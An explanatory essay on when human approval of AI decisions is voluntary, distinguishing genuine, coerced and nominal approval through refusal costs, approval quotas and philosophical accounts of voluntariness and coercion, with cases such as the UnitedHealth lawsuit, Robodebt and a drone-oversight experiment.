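# When Is Human Approval of an AI Decision Voluntary? Costly Refusal and Accept-by-Default Systems

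## What does approving an AI decision involve, and what can make it involuntary?

Human approval of an AI decision is a step at which a person accepts or refuses what an AI system has proposed before, for example, an agency stops a benefit, a hospital changes a treatment or a bank turns down a loan. Organisations add this step partly because they do not fully trust the systems and partly because the law requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that responds partly to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

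An approval is voluntary, roughly speaking, when the person who gave it was free to refuse. A reviewer may lack that freedom because they expect a reprimand for refusing, have no time to refuse, or have a refuse button that changes nothing. The record shows "approved" in all of these situations, so it takes some work to find out what the person decided, if anything.

### The approval step

An AI system makes a proposal about a case, such as a diagnosis, a risk score with an action attached, or a list of files to delete. A person looks at the proposal, or at least has the chance to, and accepts or refuses it. The proposal takes effect if the person accepts it. After a refusal, the case goes to a colleague, to a manual procedure or back to the system, or it goes nowhere because the organisation has kept no other way to handle it.

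The approver is the person who accepts or refuses the AI's decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system and sets the approver's working conditions, including the length of the queue and the treatment of staff who often refuse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the term "deployer" from the AI Act, which separates the deployer from the provider that develops the system. The people affected, such as patients, claimants and applicants, usually have no part in the approval, and some do not know that an automated system was used in their case.

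One person can hold several of these roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and stop to ask the user's permission. The user wants the task done and is also the only check on how the agent does it.

Approval steps differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call an approval requirement a gate, because the process produces no result without the person's action. A veto window is a switch, because the decision goes through unless somebody steps in before time runs out. One machine can have both, such as a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. An older scale of automation puts gates and veto windows on adjacent levels, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority.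 Baum and Laux object that the human's role changes in kind between the two. This matters for voluntariness because an exhausted approver who does nothing holds up the decision at a gate but lets it through at a switch.

An approval has three jobs:

- It gives permission for an action that the AI system may not take alone.
- It catches errors before they do harm.
- It settles who answers for the result.

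Mitchell and colleagues trace the use of approval to give permission to debates about autonomous weapons, and its use to catch errors to aviation. The question of who is responsible for a decision tends to come up after an accident, and Gaube and colleagues warn that some arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. Whether an involuntary approval can still serve any of these purposes is a question for ethics and law.

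### Genuine, coerced and nominal approval

In a genuine approval, the person considers the case, could refuse with bearable consequences, and accepts because the proposal looks right. Breast cancer screening, as Baum and Laux describe it, fits this description well enough if working conditions are decent. The AI system flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram. The radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history, and decides whether to recommend follow-up tests. The radiologist's agreement with the flag gives the patient information because the radiologist would have disagreed if the flag had looked wrong.

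In a coerced approval, the person decides to approve, but only because someone's pressure has left no acceptable alternative, meaning none that a person could reasonably be expected to take. For example, the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that the company set targets to keep patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the length projected by an AI model, nH Predict, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. UnitedHealth denies using the model for coverage decisions. A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that those decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The case was still running in March 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth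 to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. If the allegation is true, an employee who thought a patient needed another week could still have said so, but only by risking their job.

A nominal approval is a recorded approval that reflects no decision, because the outcome would have been the same whatever the approver thought of the case. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, came close to producing one in an experiment. Their 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For one group, a simulated AI system greyed out every action except one. They could click the remaining action or reject everything, which would not have rescued the drone. They rejected everything in only 22 of some 700 decisions.

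The researchers made the last simulated flight crash regardless of what participants chose, then asked how responsible they felt. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the researchers found no significant difference among the groups that had a choice. Feelings in a simulation are weak evidence about who is responsible, but they do suggest that people notice when their click decides nothing.

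Coerced and nominal approvals can look identical in a log file, but only the coerced approver makes a decision. An insurance employee who approves under threat of dismissal could have accepted dismissal and put a different judgment on file. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-option" for an option that only seems to influence the system. Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the human's actions by default. The paper separates pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for fun. A coerced approver has a real option to refuse, which somebody has made unattractive. If the only way to refuse is a pseudo-option, the approver has no decision to make and so cannot be coerced into one.

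A person can click a working approval button without making a decision, though. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, even a routine one, because nothing happens without it. But someone who clicks "accept" on every case without opening it would accept a terrible proposal as readily as a good one. Their approval is nominal because the click causes the outcome without reflecting any view of the case. Mitchell and colleagues report that users of AI agents drift toward this behavior, approving one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. This is usually called approval fatigue.

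The distinction matters in practice because withdrawing a threat frees a coerced approver but doesn't help someone whose refusals have no effect or who has stopped reading the cases.

### The pressures on an approver

Much of the difficulty of refusing comes from the refusal cost, which is everything the approver loses or risks by refusing but would not by accepting, such as time, effort, standing, pay and legal exposure.

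Penalties directly make it harder to override an AI system, meaning to reject or change what it recommended. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes operators who leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. A penalty doesn't have to be intended as a punishment. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to file a report after each override may deter people who doubt that they could explain themselves well in writing.

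Some deployers say that they apply no such pressure. Britain's Home Office uses a rule-based tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. If that holds in practice, it differs meaningfully from a 1% target. Even without targets, though, rejecting a recommendation could take longer than accepting it, and managers could think less of staff who reject many.

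Competition pressures reviewers indirectly. A company whose rivals let AI decisions through unchecked may conclude that slow reviewers would make it uncompetitive, and its managers then raise the reviewers' quotas. Nobody needs to threaten anyone for this to happen, so it is hard to say whether "coercion" is the right word.

Time pressure can undermine an approval. Sterz and colleagues note that a person with a few seconds to react may not grasp what is wrong, and that a person with only a split second to override may not manage to press the button. Targets can have a similar effect on slower work. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, and according to the EDPS, many employees processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

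An approver may also have no fallback for a refused case. A fallback is a working way to make the decision without the AI system, and organisations can lose theirs without quite noticing. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. Susan has asked not to work a particular shift. She spends the week looking for someone on the staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and turns up for the shift. Susan is affected by the schedule rather than approving it, but a ward manager asked to sign it off would be no better placed, because no one in the building could act on an objection.

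The last factor is the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. A deployer can make a recommendation take effect unless somebody objects, or can tick the "accept" box in advance. Refusing may then have little downside, but the person still has to act to refuse and not to accept.

These pressures often occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also says that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The resulting approvals don't all fit one label. An adviser who could enter an override but would face the manager's anger was under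 pressure, perhaps enough to count as coercion. Approval was nominal if the manager could undo any override, or if the adviser was too busy to look at the category.

### Understanding the case is a separate condition

Someone can be entirely free to refuse and still approve badly. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A person can easily have causal power without epistemic access, or the reverse. A night-shift operator may have a working stop button but not realize it is time to press it, while a colleague in the next room may see the danger on a screen but have no way to stop the system.

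People who are free to disagree with an AI can still fail to judge its suggestions well. In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI aid. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. This over-reliance is called automation bias. Better training or information might reduce it, but a right to refuse would not, because the radiologists saw no reason to refuse.

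The literature often treats a reviewer's lack of understanding and lack of freedom to refuse as one problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), for example, uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for any arrangement in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need to do so. This is a sensible checklist for a deployer, but expertise and evidence concern understanding, authority and protection concern freedom to refuse, and time bears on both. Voluntariness, in the sense that matters for coerced and nominal approval, is about the freedom to refuse.

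### The benefits officer

An invented example helps to distinguish the pressures. A benefits officer at a public agency reviews an AI system's recommendations on what to do with each claim. The officer has 420 minutes to get through 120 recommendations. Accepting one takes a single click, but refusing one requires a written reason, which takes 15 minutes.

The officer is the approver, the agency is the deployer, and the claimants are the people affected. The agency set the size of the queue and the rule about written reasons. The refuse button works and nobody has threatened the officer, but the queue and the time it takes to write reasons limit how many cases the officer can refuse in a day.

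## Is a choice voluntary when every alternative is unacceptable?

The benefits officer can refuse any recommendation, but each refusal has bad consequences for the officer. Philosophers disagree about whether such consequences can make a choice involuntary. Some hold that people who give in to pressure still choose voluntarily, however bad the alternative was. Others hold that a choice is involuntary if nobody could reasonably ask the person to take the alternative.

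### Aristotle's mixed actions

Aristotle took up this problem in the fourth century BC, in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. His clearest cases of compulsion are ones in which the person contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries someone away. Actions taken under pressure are harder to classify, such as throwing a ship's cargo into the sea during a storm. Nobody wants to lose cargo, but "any sensible person" would throw it overboard to save himself and the crew (Standard Ebooks text).

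Aristotle calls such actions mixed. In the abstract they are involuntary, because no one would choose them for their own sake. But he thinks they are more like voluntary actions, because the person wants to do them at the time and could hold back. He compares them with giving in to a tyrant who holds someone's parents and children and will kill them unless that person does "something shameful" (*Book III*, Crisp's translation). People already disputed whether giving in to the tyrant was voluntary.

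If giving in to pressure is more or less voluntary, any excuse for it must rest on something other than its being involuntary. Aristotle considers what the person did and what they did it for. He thinks people deserve praise for enduring disgrace or pain to achieve something great, and blame for enduring disgrace for something trivial. They deserve pardon if they do wrong under pressure that no one could bear. But he thinks no pressure excuses some acts, and he finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, a character in Euripides, claims that circumstances compelled him to kill his mother.

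An employee who approves a bad recommendation in order to keep their job therefore acts voluntarily, or nearly so. Whether to blame the employee is a separate question that depends partly on how much harm the approval did.

### Olsaretti's definition

As Ben Colburn explains in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti instead counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. She counts all other choices as voluntary.

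Olsaretti wants an objective standard for whether an alternative is acceptable, and tentatively suggests well-being. She rejects the chooser's own opinion as the standard because someone who thinks champagne is the only drink worth having would then drink it non-voluntarily at every party, and would not be responsible for doing so. She doesn't spell out the objective standard in full, but Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives her example of an option that clearly fails it, one that would leave a person without basic needs such as food, water or shelter.

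Olsaretti separates voluntariness from freedom, which she understands as the absence of anything that prevents a person from acting. She illustrates the difference with two invented women:

- Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She would like to leave, and nobody would stop her, but she would die on the journey. She is free to leave, but stays non-voluntarily.
- Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that no one can get through. She is unfree, but she likes the city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily.

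An employee who is free to refuse an AI's recommendation, but would lose their livelihood by doing so, is like Daisy. Someone whose refuse button is disconnected, but who thinks the recommendation is right, is like Wendy.

The desert keeps Daisy from leaving, but nobody put it there for that purpose, so a choice can be non-voluntary without anyone applying pressure. Coerced approvals are the non-voluntary approvals that result from someone's pressure, and we need a theory of coercion to determine what counts as pressure. A reviewer who accepts every case unread, with a working refuse button and no penalty for using it, gives only nominal approval but always has an acceptable alternative. Those approvals are voluntary on Olsaretti's definition, so we can use it to identify coerced approvals but not nominal ones.

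### Workers who take hazardous jobs

Olsaretti developed her account in an argument about markets. In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), she criticises the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's rights-based definition of voluntariness, under which a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily as long as nobody violated their rights in limiting those options. Her recurring counterexample is a worker who takes a dangerous, badly paid job because the alternative is starvation. On her account, the choice is non-voluntary because the worker makes it for lack of an acceptable alternative, even if the employer has done nothing illegal.

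G. A. Cohen asked the same question in the title of his 1987 essay, *Are disadvantaged workers who take hazardous jobs forced to take hazardous jobs*. *Do Workers Lose Their Rights?*, from the Marxists Internet Archive, reports his objection to defining freedom in terms of rights. If only wrongful restrictions made people unfree, a justly imprisoned criminal would not be in prison by force, which is absurd. The objection applies to approvals too. An employer may have the legal right to dismiss a reviewer who overrides the AI system, but the reviewer's fear of dismissal is just as strong a reason to approve.

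Bornschein accepts Olsaretti's definition for the sake of argument but disputes what she infers from it. If a lack of acceptable alternatives made agreements unenforceable, very poor people could hardly make a binding contract with anyone, and would find it even harder to escape poverty. This is a fair warning about consequences, but it doesn't refute the definition, because an agreement can be non-voluntary and still be enforceable.

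The hazardous job example also shows that whether someone takes a job voluntarily is a separate question from whether they make choices within it voluntarily. Someone who becomes a claims reviewer because the alternative is hunger takes the job non-voluntarily. But if they can refuse a recommendation without risking the job, the threat of hunger that led them to take it has no bearing on whether they approve recommendations voluntarily.

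### What the approver believes

Colburn agrees with the core of Olsaretti's definition but thinks it needs two amendments. The first concerns beliefs, because people act on the options they think they have. He gives the example of two bank managers.

A robber points a gun at Hilda and tells her to open the safe. She opens it because she thinks he will shoot her otherwise, but the gun is empty. Later the same robber threatens Grace, who has heard Hilda's story and assumes the gun is empty again. She opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers, but this time the gun is loaded. Both women were wrong about whether they had an acceptable alternative. Hilda had one but acted non-voluntarily, and Grace acted voluntarily although she had none.

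Only some mistaken beliefs have this effect. Hilda was wrong about the facts but right that being shot is unacceptable. The champagne drinker is wrong about what counts as unacceptable. An approver who expects to lose their home if they refuse resembles Hilda, even if they are mistaken. One who knows that refusing would lead only to a slightly awkward conversation, and finds that intolerable, is more like the champagne drinker.

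Colburn considers the objection that people may be to blame for their ignorance. For example, an approver could have asked about the penalty but didn't. He replies that this would be an earlier failing, which can be criticized separately but doesn't change whether the later choice was voluntary. A deployer that removes a penalty must therefore also make sure staff know it is gone.

Olsaretti (2008) accepts this amendment in a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, but asks what justifies counting some kinds of belief and not others. Her 2008 definition, as quoted by Bornschein, refers to the alternatives the chooser believes she faces.

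### Whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary

They disagree about the second amendment. Colburn holds that an alternative is unacceptable in the relevant sense only if it would seriously harm the chooser or someone whose well-being the chooser treats as their own, so moral wrongness alone is not enough.

Colburn's argument starts with a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in because doing anything else would be unacceptable. If morally unacceptable alternatives made a choice non-voluntary, the rescue would be non-voluntary, and so would every other act that someone does because morality demands it. Olsaretti ties responsibility to voluntariness, so the swimmer would then not be responsible for the rescue and would deserve no praise for it. Colburn thinks that people in cases like Daisy's and Hilda's are forced by the prospect of something terrible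 happening to them, which the swimmer does not face. Aristotle similarly denied that noble motives compel people, since all our acts would then be compulsory.

Olsaretti still maintains that the moral character of a person's options should affect whether the choice is voluntary. One of Colburn's own cases shows why someone might agree with her. To avoid starving, Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides, so he acts non-voluntarily. Now suppose that he could also have grown coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, but turned this down because it was wrong. On Colburn's account, Carlos then takes the farm job voluntarily, because he had an alternative that would not have harmed him. Colburn accepts this result because he thinks that Carlos deserves praise for resisting the coca farm, and that nobody can deserve praise for a non-voluntary act. He adds that Carlos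 may have other excuses, and that there may be other reasons to improve conditions on the farm.

The result seems less plausible in a workplace. Suppose an insurer tells an employee to approve the AI system's discharge date or lose the job. The employee could avoid both by falsifying the patient's record so that the system recommends a longer stay, and would suffer no harm because nobody would ever find out. On Colburn's account, an honest employee who refuses to falsify the record and approves the date has approved it voluntarily, while a less scrupulous colleague who never noticed the option of falsifying it has approved non-voluntarily. It is hard to see why the chance to commit fraud should make the insurer's threat matter less.

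A compromise would account for both the swimmer and the employee. It could treat morally wrong alternatives, such as fraud and coca farming, as unacceptable, but still count a choice as non-voluntary only if the person made it to avoid serious harm. Carlos and the employee would then act non-voluntarily because they are avoiding serious harm, while the swimmer, who is not, would act voluntarily. We can still praise Carlos for turning down the coca farm, because he made that choice voluntarily and it is separate from his choice to take the pesticide job.

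### Williams and Queloz on keeping the idea modest

The British philosopher Bernard Williams used a much simpler notion. As Queloz (2021) reconstructs it in *The essential superficiality of the voluntary and the moralization of psychology*, a person does something fully voluntarily if it is an intentional aspect of an action they perform in a normal state of mind.

Williams illustrates "intentional aspect" with an episode from Homer. Telemachus hides weapons in a storeroom to keep them from his mother's suitors, but he accidentally leaves the door ajar and the suitors get them back. An approver may similarly click "accept" to clear a queue without opening the case, and so stop a particular claimant's benefit without meaning to. Williams's definition is therefore of some help in judging whether nominal approvals are voluntary, but Olsaretti's is not.

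Williams counted coerced acts as voluntary, because a person who gives in to a threat has usually thought about it and decided. He considered coercion a topic for the theory of freedom. Queloz thinks this makes the concept of voluntariness less useful than it could be. In his view, people need the concept partly so that blame falls on what they control, and partly so that they can foresee what others will hold against them. A serious threat takes away much of a person's control, so Queloz adds that a voluntary action must be uncoerced. He also allows that an act can be more or less voluntary.

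Queloz follows Williams, who called the idea of the voluntary "essentially superficial". Both oppose attempts to deepen it by looking for actions that come purely from a person's will, with no contribution from luck. Queloz suspects that people make these attempts because they want responsibility to be ultimately fair, which would require everyone to have an equal opportunity to act well and total control over whether they do. No human action passes this test, because upbringing and circumstances shape all of them. Queloz defends using the idea of the voluntary in judgments of blame, but he objects to making it so demanding that it no longer distinguishes some actions from others.

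The same thing could easily happen with approvals. A reviewer's trust in software depends partly on their training, their temperament and their need for a wage. A critic who counted all of these against voluntariness would conclude that no employee has ever voluntarily approved anything. That conclusion would not help anyone distinguish a reviewer who fears dismissal from one who doesn't.

### Four approvers

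Four invented cases show where the accounts part ways. In each one, a person approves an AI system's recommendation.

- The frightened approver thinks the recommendation is wrong but approves it because the manager dismisses people who refuse. The approver has no savings and no prospect of other work.
- The agreeing approver works for the same manager in the same circumstances, but thinks the recommendation is right and would approve it without the threat.
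- The mistaken approver also has no savings, thinks the recommendation is wrong, and approves it for fear of dismissal. In fact the deployer has never punished a refusal and never would.
- The doctor would like to check a proposed treatment first but approves it because the patient would come to serious harm during the delay. The hospital would not penalise a refusal.

None of the philosophers discusses these cases, so the verdicts below are what their definitions seem to imply.

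| Approver | Aristotle | Olsaretti | Colburn | Williams | Queloz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | Mixed, nearer voluntary | Non-voluntary | Non-voluntary | Voluntary | Less than fully voluntary |
| Agreeing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Probably voluntary |
| Mistaken | Mixed, nearer voluntary | Non-voluntary | Non-voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless someone bluffed |
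| Doctor | Mixed, nearer voluntary | Possibly non-voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The dispute over the frightened approver is partly about words. Aristotle and Williams can both excuse this person without calling the approval involuntary. Olsaretti's usage is more convenient for sorting approvals because it gives the frightened approver and the agreeing approver different labels.

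The accounts disagree more substantially about the mistaken approver. Olsaretti and Colburn look at the approver's reasons, which are the same as the frightened approver's. Queloz's definition requires that nobody coerced the person, and this approval meets that requirement. It would not if a manager had hinted at dismissals without meaning it, because an empty threat can coerce, as Hilda's robber did with an empty gun. If the approver misread the mood of the office, the approval was non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account, but nobody coerced the approver. The term "coerced approval" therefore doesn't fit, and the remedy is to tell the approver the truth.

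Whether the doctor's approval is voluntary depends on whether moral reasons count. Colburn makes an exception for people whose well-being the chooser treats as their own, which complicates his answer. The exception clearly covers a parent approving treatment for a child. If it also covered devoted doctors, they would approve non-voluntarily in cases where indifferent doctors approved voluntarily, which seems backwards. Colburn only sketches the exception, and it probably has to exclude professional concern.

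There is good reason to call the doctor's approval voluntary, because the doctor weighed the patient's interests and acted on them, which is what the hospital employs doctors to do. The hospital may still deserve criticism if it caused the delay, for instance by employing too few staff to check treatments promptly. As Colburn says of Carlos's farm, others can have reason to improve the conditions in which someone makes a choice even when the choice is voluntary.

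### How bad an alternative has to be

Every verdict that depends on acceptability assumes that losing a job is bad enough to make an alternative unacceptable. For Colburn, an alternative is unacceptable if it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear the loss, so a trivial harm doesn't qualify. An alternative also doesn't become unacceptable just because another option is far better. If an approver would earn a large bonus by accepting and ordinary pay by refusing, refusing is still an acceptable alternative.

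An objective standard can give different results for different people because it ignores their tastes but not their circumstances. Dismissal might leave one reviewer unable to pay rent, while a colleague with a second income could look for work in reasonable comfort. The same threat of dismissal could therefore make the first reviewer's approval non-voluntary but not the colleague's, so reading the deployer's disciplinary policy isn't enough to determine whether an approval is voluntary.

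Aristotle's threshold is higher, since he reserves pardon for pressure that no one could bear. It also varies with the deed, because he thinks some deeds are so bad that a person ought to die rather than do them. Colburn judges each alternative on its own merits, so the gravity of what the person approves doesn't affect whether dismissal is acceptable. Both approaches are useful, because the harm an approval did shouldn't affect whether it was voluntary but plausibly should affect whether we forgive the reviewer.

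Colburn argues that motives still matter, in reply to the objection that the idea of voluntariness is redundant if so much depends on what people can reasonably be expected to bear. The frightened approver and the agreeing approver face the same loss, but only the frightened one approves to avoid it.

Small burdens that add up are a harder case. Each refusal takes the benefits officer 15 minutes, which is bearable on its own, but 28 refusals would fill the 420-minute day and leave 92 claims untouched. An officer who refused every doubtful recommendation might soon lose their job, though no single refusal would be the cause.

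Colburn discusses a case with the same structure, about a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death. He argues that a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part the person carries out now is non-voluntary. One more drink probably wouldn't kill the drinker, so giving up is voluntary. By the same reasoning, each of the officer's approvals is voluntary, and so is a general policy of approving doubtful claims. That seems too lenient. A deployer could make consistent refusal ruinous while keeping the consequences of each refusal minor, and every approval would still count as voluntary. A better test is whether the approver could refuse whenever they disagreed without unacceptable consequences. If they would lose their livelihood by doing so, they have no acceptable alternative, even if a single refusal would do them little harm.

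### When agreement and fear would each be enough

The agreeing approver has two reasons to approve, and either would have been enough. Colburn handles such cases by defining an act as non-voluntary if the person does it only because the other options would seriously harm them. The agreeing approver has another sufficient reason, so the approval is voluntary. As Bornschein describes Olsaretti's account, people are not forced into a choice if they would have made it even with acceptable alternatives available. His example is citizens who pay their taxes from a sense of justice. They would face penalties for not paying, but they pay voluntarily if the penalties aren't why they pay.

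Both tests count approval as voluntary when the approver agrees with the recommendation. They can give different results when neither agreement nor fear would be enough alone. One example is a reviewer who thinks a recommendation may well be right but would refuse it if refusing were safe. Read strictly, Colburn's test makes this approval voluntary, since the reviewer didn't approve only out of fear. The other test makes it non-voluntary because the reviewer would have refused without the threat. The second answer is better for sorting approvals, because reviewers are rarely certain and a threat still changes the decision even if it works only on people with some doubt about their own judgment.

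Even when an approval is voluntary by both tests, calling it that may mislead people. The agreeing approver would have given in to the threat if they had disagreed, so other people can't rely on the approval as a sign that the recommendation was sound. Some writers require more than a suitable motive. In *The Case of the Burnside Foundry* (1984), Mary Gibson argues that workers can give informed consent to workplace hazards only if they have an effective right to refuse unsafe assignments. If the same condition applied to approvals, neither the agreeing approver nor Wendy, behind her fence, would meet it.

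As Colburn admits, it is also difficult to find out which reason moved someone. Approvers themselves may not know, particularly if the threat discouraged them from looking closely for errors. A deployer might claim that its penalties are harmless because the staff agree with the AI system anyway. Bornschein points out that if everyone could be relied on to pay taxes from a sense of justice, the state would not need penalties for those who don't. By the same reasoning, a deployer that is confident its staff agree could drop the penalties and see whether the approval rate changes.

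## Do pressure from employers and competition between firms amount to coercion?

A threat of dismissal can leave an approver with no acceptable alternative, which makes the approval non-voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. That doesn't settle whether the employer has coerced the approver. Hardly anybody calls it coercion when employers dismiss people who stop turning up for work, but most people would call it coercion if a manager threatened to dismiss an employee for refusing sex. A demand to approve an AI system's recommendations could resemble either case.

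Suppose a health insurer employs a reviewer to check 100 AI recommendations a week about whether to pay for a treatment. The reviewer must approve at least 95 of them or lose the job. In a normal week about three look wrong, so the reviewer refuses those three and the rule makes no difference. One week, after a faulty software update, 12 look wrong. The reviewer refuses five and approves the other seven for fear of dismissal. The remaining 88 approvals are voluntary because the reviewer agrees with them, so if the insurer coerced any approvals, it coerced only those seven.

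### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which one person coerces another by announcing a bad consequence for some action, if the other person believes the announcement and refrains at least partly to avoid the consequence. The insurer's rule fits this description, but so do many ordinary sales. For example, a travel agent won't provide a holiday to customers who keep their money, which is an unwelcome consequence of not paying.

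Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber who says he will shoot people if they keep their wallets is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, because people who keep their money don't normally get free holidays.

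Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required, and in his best-known example the two meanings give different answers. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is that nobody beats or owns the slave. Nozick uses the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

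*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts to demand an unpleasant task as well. If the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all, an addict who refuses and gets nothing is no worse off than under the moral baseline. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick judges the new demand against that and counts it as a threat.

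The same method gives different results for the insurer depending on the rule's history. If the insurer introduces the rule while the reviewer is already employed, reviewers who could previously refuse 12 recommendations and keep their jobs will now be dismissed for it. By the statistical baseline, that is a threat. But if the rule is ten years old and the insurer has dismissed everyone who broke it, a reviewer who refuses 12 can expect dismissal, so the rule is no longer a threat by that baseline. It would be odd if an employer could turn a threat into ordinary working conditions just by carrying it out for long enough.

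The moral baseline avoids this result only if the insurer ought not to dismiss people for refusing recommendations that look wrong. If the insurer may set whatever rate it likes, the old rule isn't a threat by either baseline. The reviewer's preferences can't supply the baseline either. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences as the baseline in every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would often prefer to be paid for nothing. Under his proposal, an employer who dismissed such workers for doing no work would be coercing them.

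### Whether the employer may set the rate

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* remains a standard work, defines coercion partly in moral terms. He holds that a coercive proposal must threaten to make the person worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and must leave them no reasonable choice but to give in. Philosophers call this kind of definition moralised. Its supporters think it explains why, in an example from Kiener's *Coercion*, "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not.

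Two cases in Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) show how prior rights affect claims of coercion. A private pharmacist charges a fair price of $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. A corrupt pharmacist, whom the state pays to dispense the medicine for free, demands $50 for it. Both customers pay the same amount for the same medicine, and both have little choice. But only the second could reasonably ask for the money back on the ground that the payment was coerced, because that customer already had a right to the medicine.

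We can construct a similar pair of cases for approvals. One insurer employs a clerk to enter decisions that a panel of doctors has already made, and dismisses clerks who enter fewer than 95 in 100. It isn't the clerk's job to refuse 12 of the panel's decisions, so the insurer is only asking the clerk to do the job. A second insurer employs a reviewer to decide whether an AI system's recommendations are right, and dismisses reviewers who approve fewer than 95 in 100. This looks much more like the case of the corrupt pharmacist, because keeping the job depends on something other than doing it properly.

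The second insurer might reply that a high refusal rate is a sign of poor work, which is sometimes true. If later checks show that only three recommendations in 100 were wrong, a reviewer who refused 20 made at least 17 mistakes, and the insurer can fairly demand improvement. But a fixed quota also applies in the week of the faulty update. If all 12 doubtful recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who correctly refuses them all will break the rule, and must approve seven of them to keep the job. An insurer may hold its reviewers to a standard of accuracy, but it is hard to see how it could be entitled to make them approve errors, particularly if it tells patients or regulators that a person checks each case. The target alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit raises the same difficulty.

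Wertheimer's other test is whether the reviewer is entitled to give in. In Kiener's illustration, someone whose flowers will be trampled unless they comply isn't entitled to kill, but someone threatened with losing an arm may be entitled to damage a car. The threat of losing their livelihood might entitle a reviewer to deny a patient a branded drug when a cheaper one works equally well, but it might not entitle them to cut off treatment that keeps someone alive. On Wertheimer's account, the insurer would then have coerced the reviewer into approving the first denial but not the second, although it used the same threat to get both.

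Zimmerman suggests a better way to handle such cases. He would say that the threat coerces the person either way, and that some people under threat have a strong obligation to resist. On this view, the reviewer who cuts off vital treatment has given a coerced approval but may still deserve blame for it.

He also objects more generally to moralised definitions. People on both sides of old arguments about wages thought they were arguing about freedom. But if coercion is by definition a violation of rights, they first have to settle who has which rights, and once they have done that, they no longer need to ask whether anyone was coerced. The same could happen in an argument about the insurer. Its managers would say they had every right to set the quota, the reviewers would deny it, and calling the quota coercive would not help settle the dispute.

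Garnett accepts a moralised definition of coercion for deciding who has acted wrongly, but thinks it leaves something out. In one of his cases, a person tells a partner who is desperately in love to leave a religious community or face a break-up. The ultimatum violates no rights, because nobody has a right to another person's company, but many people would still call it coercive. Garnett explains this with a second idea of coercion as subjection to someone else's will, which is a bad thing in a person's life. A reviewer could be subject to the insurer's will in this way even if the insurer were entitled to set the quota. The seven approvals would still follow the insurer's wishes instead of the reviewer's judgment, and a patient counting on that judgment would have lost it.

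### Whether an offer can coerce

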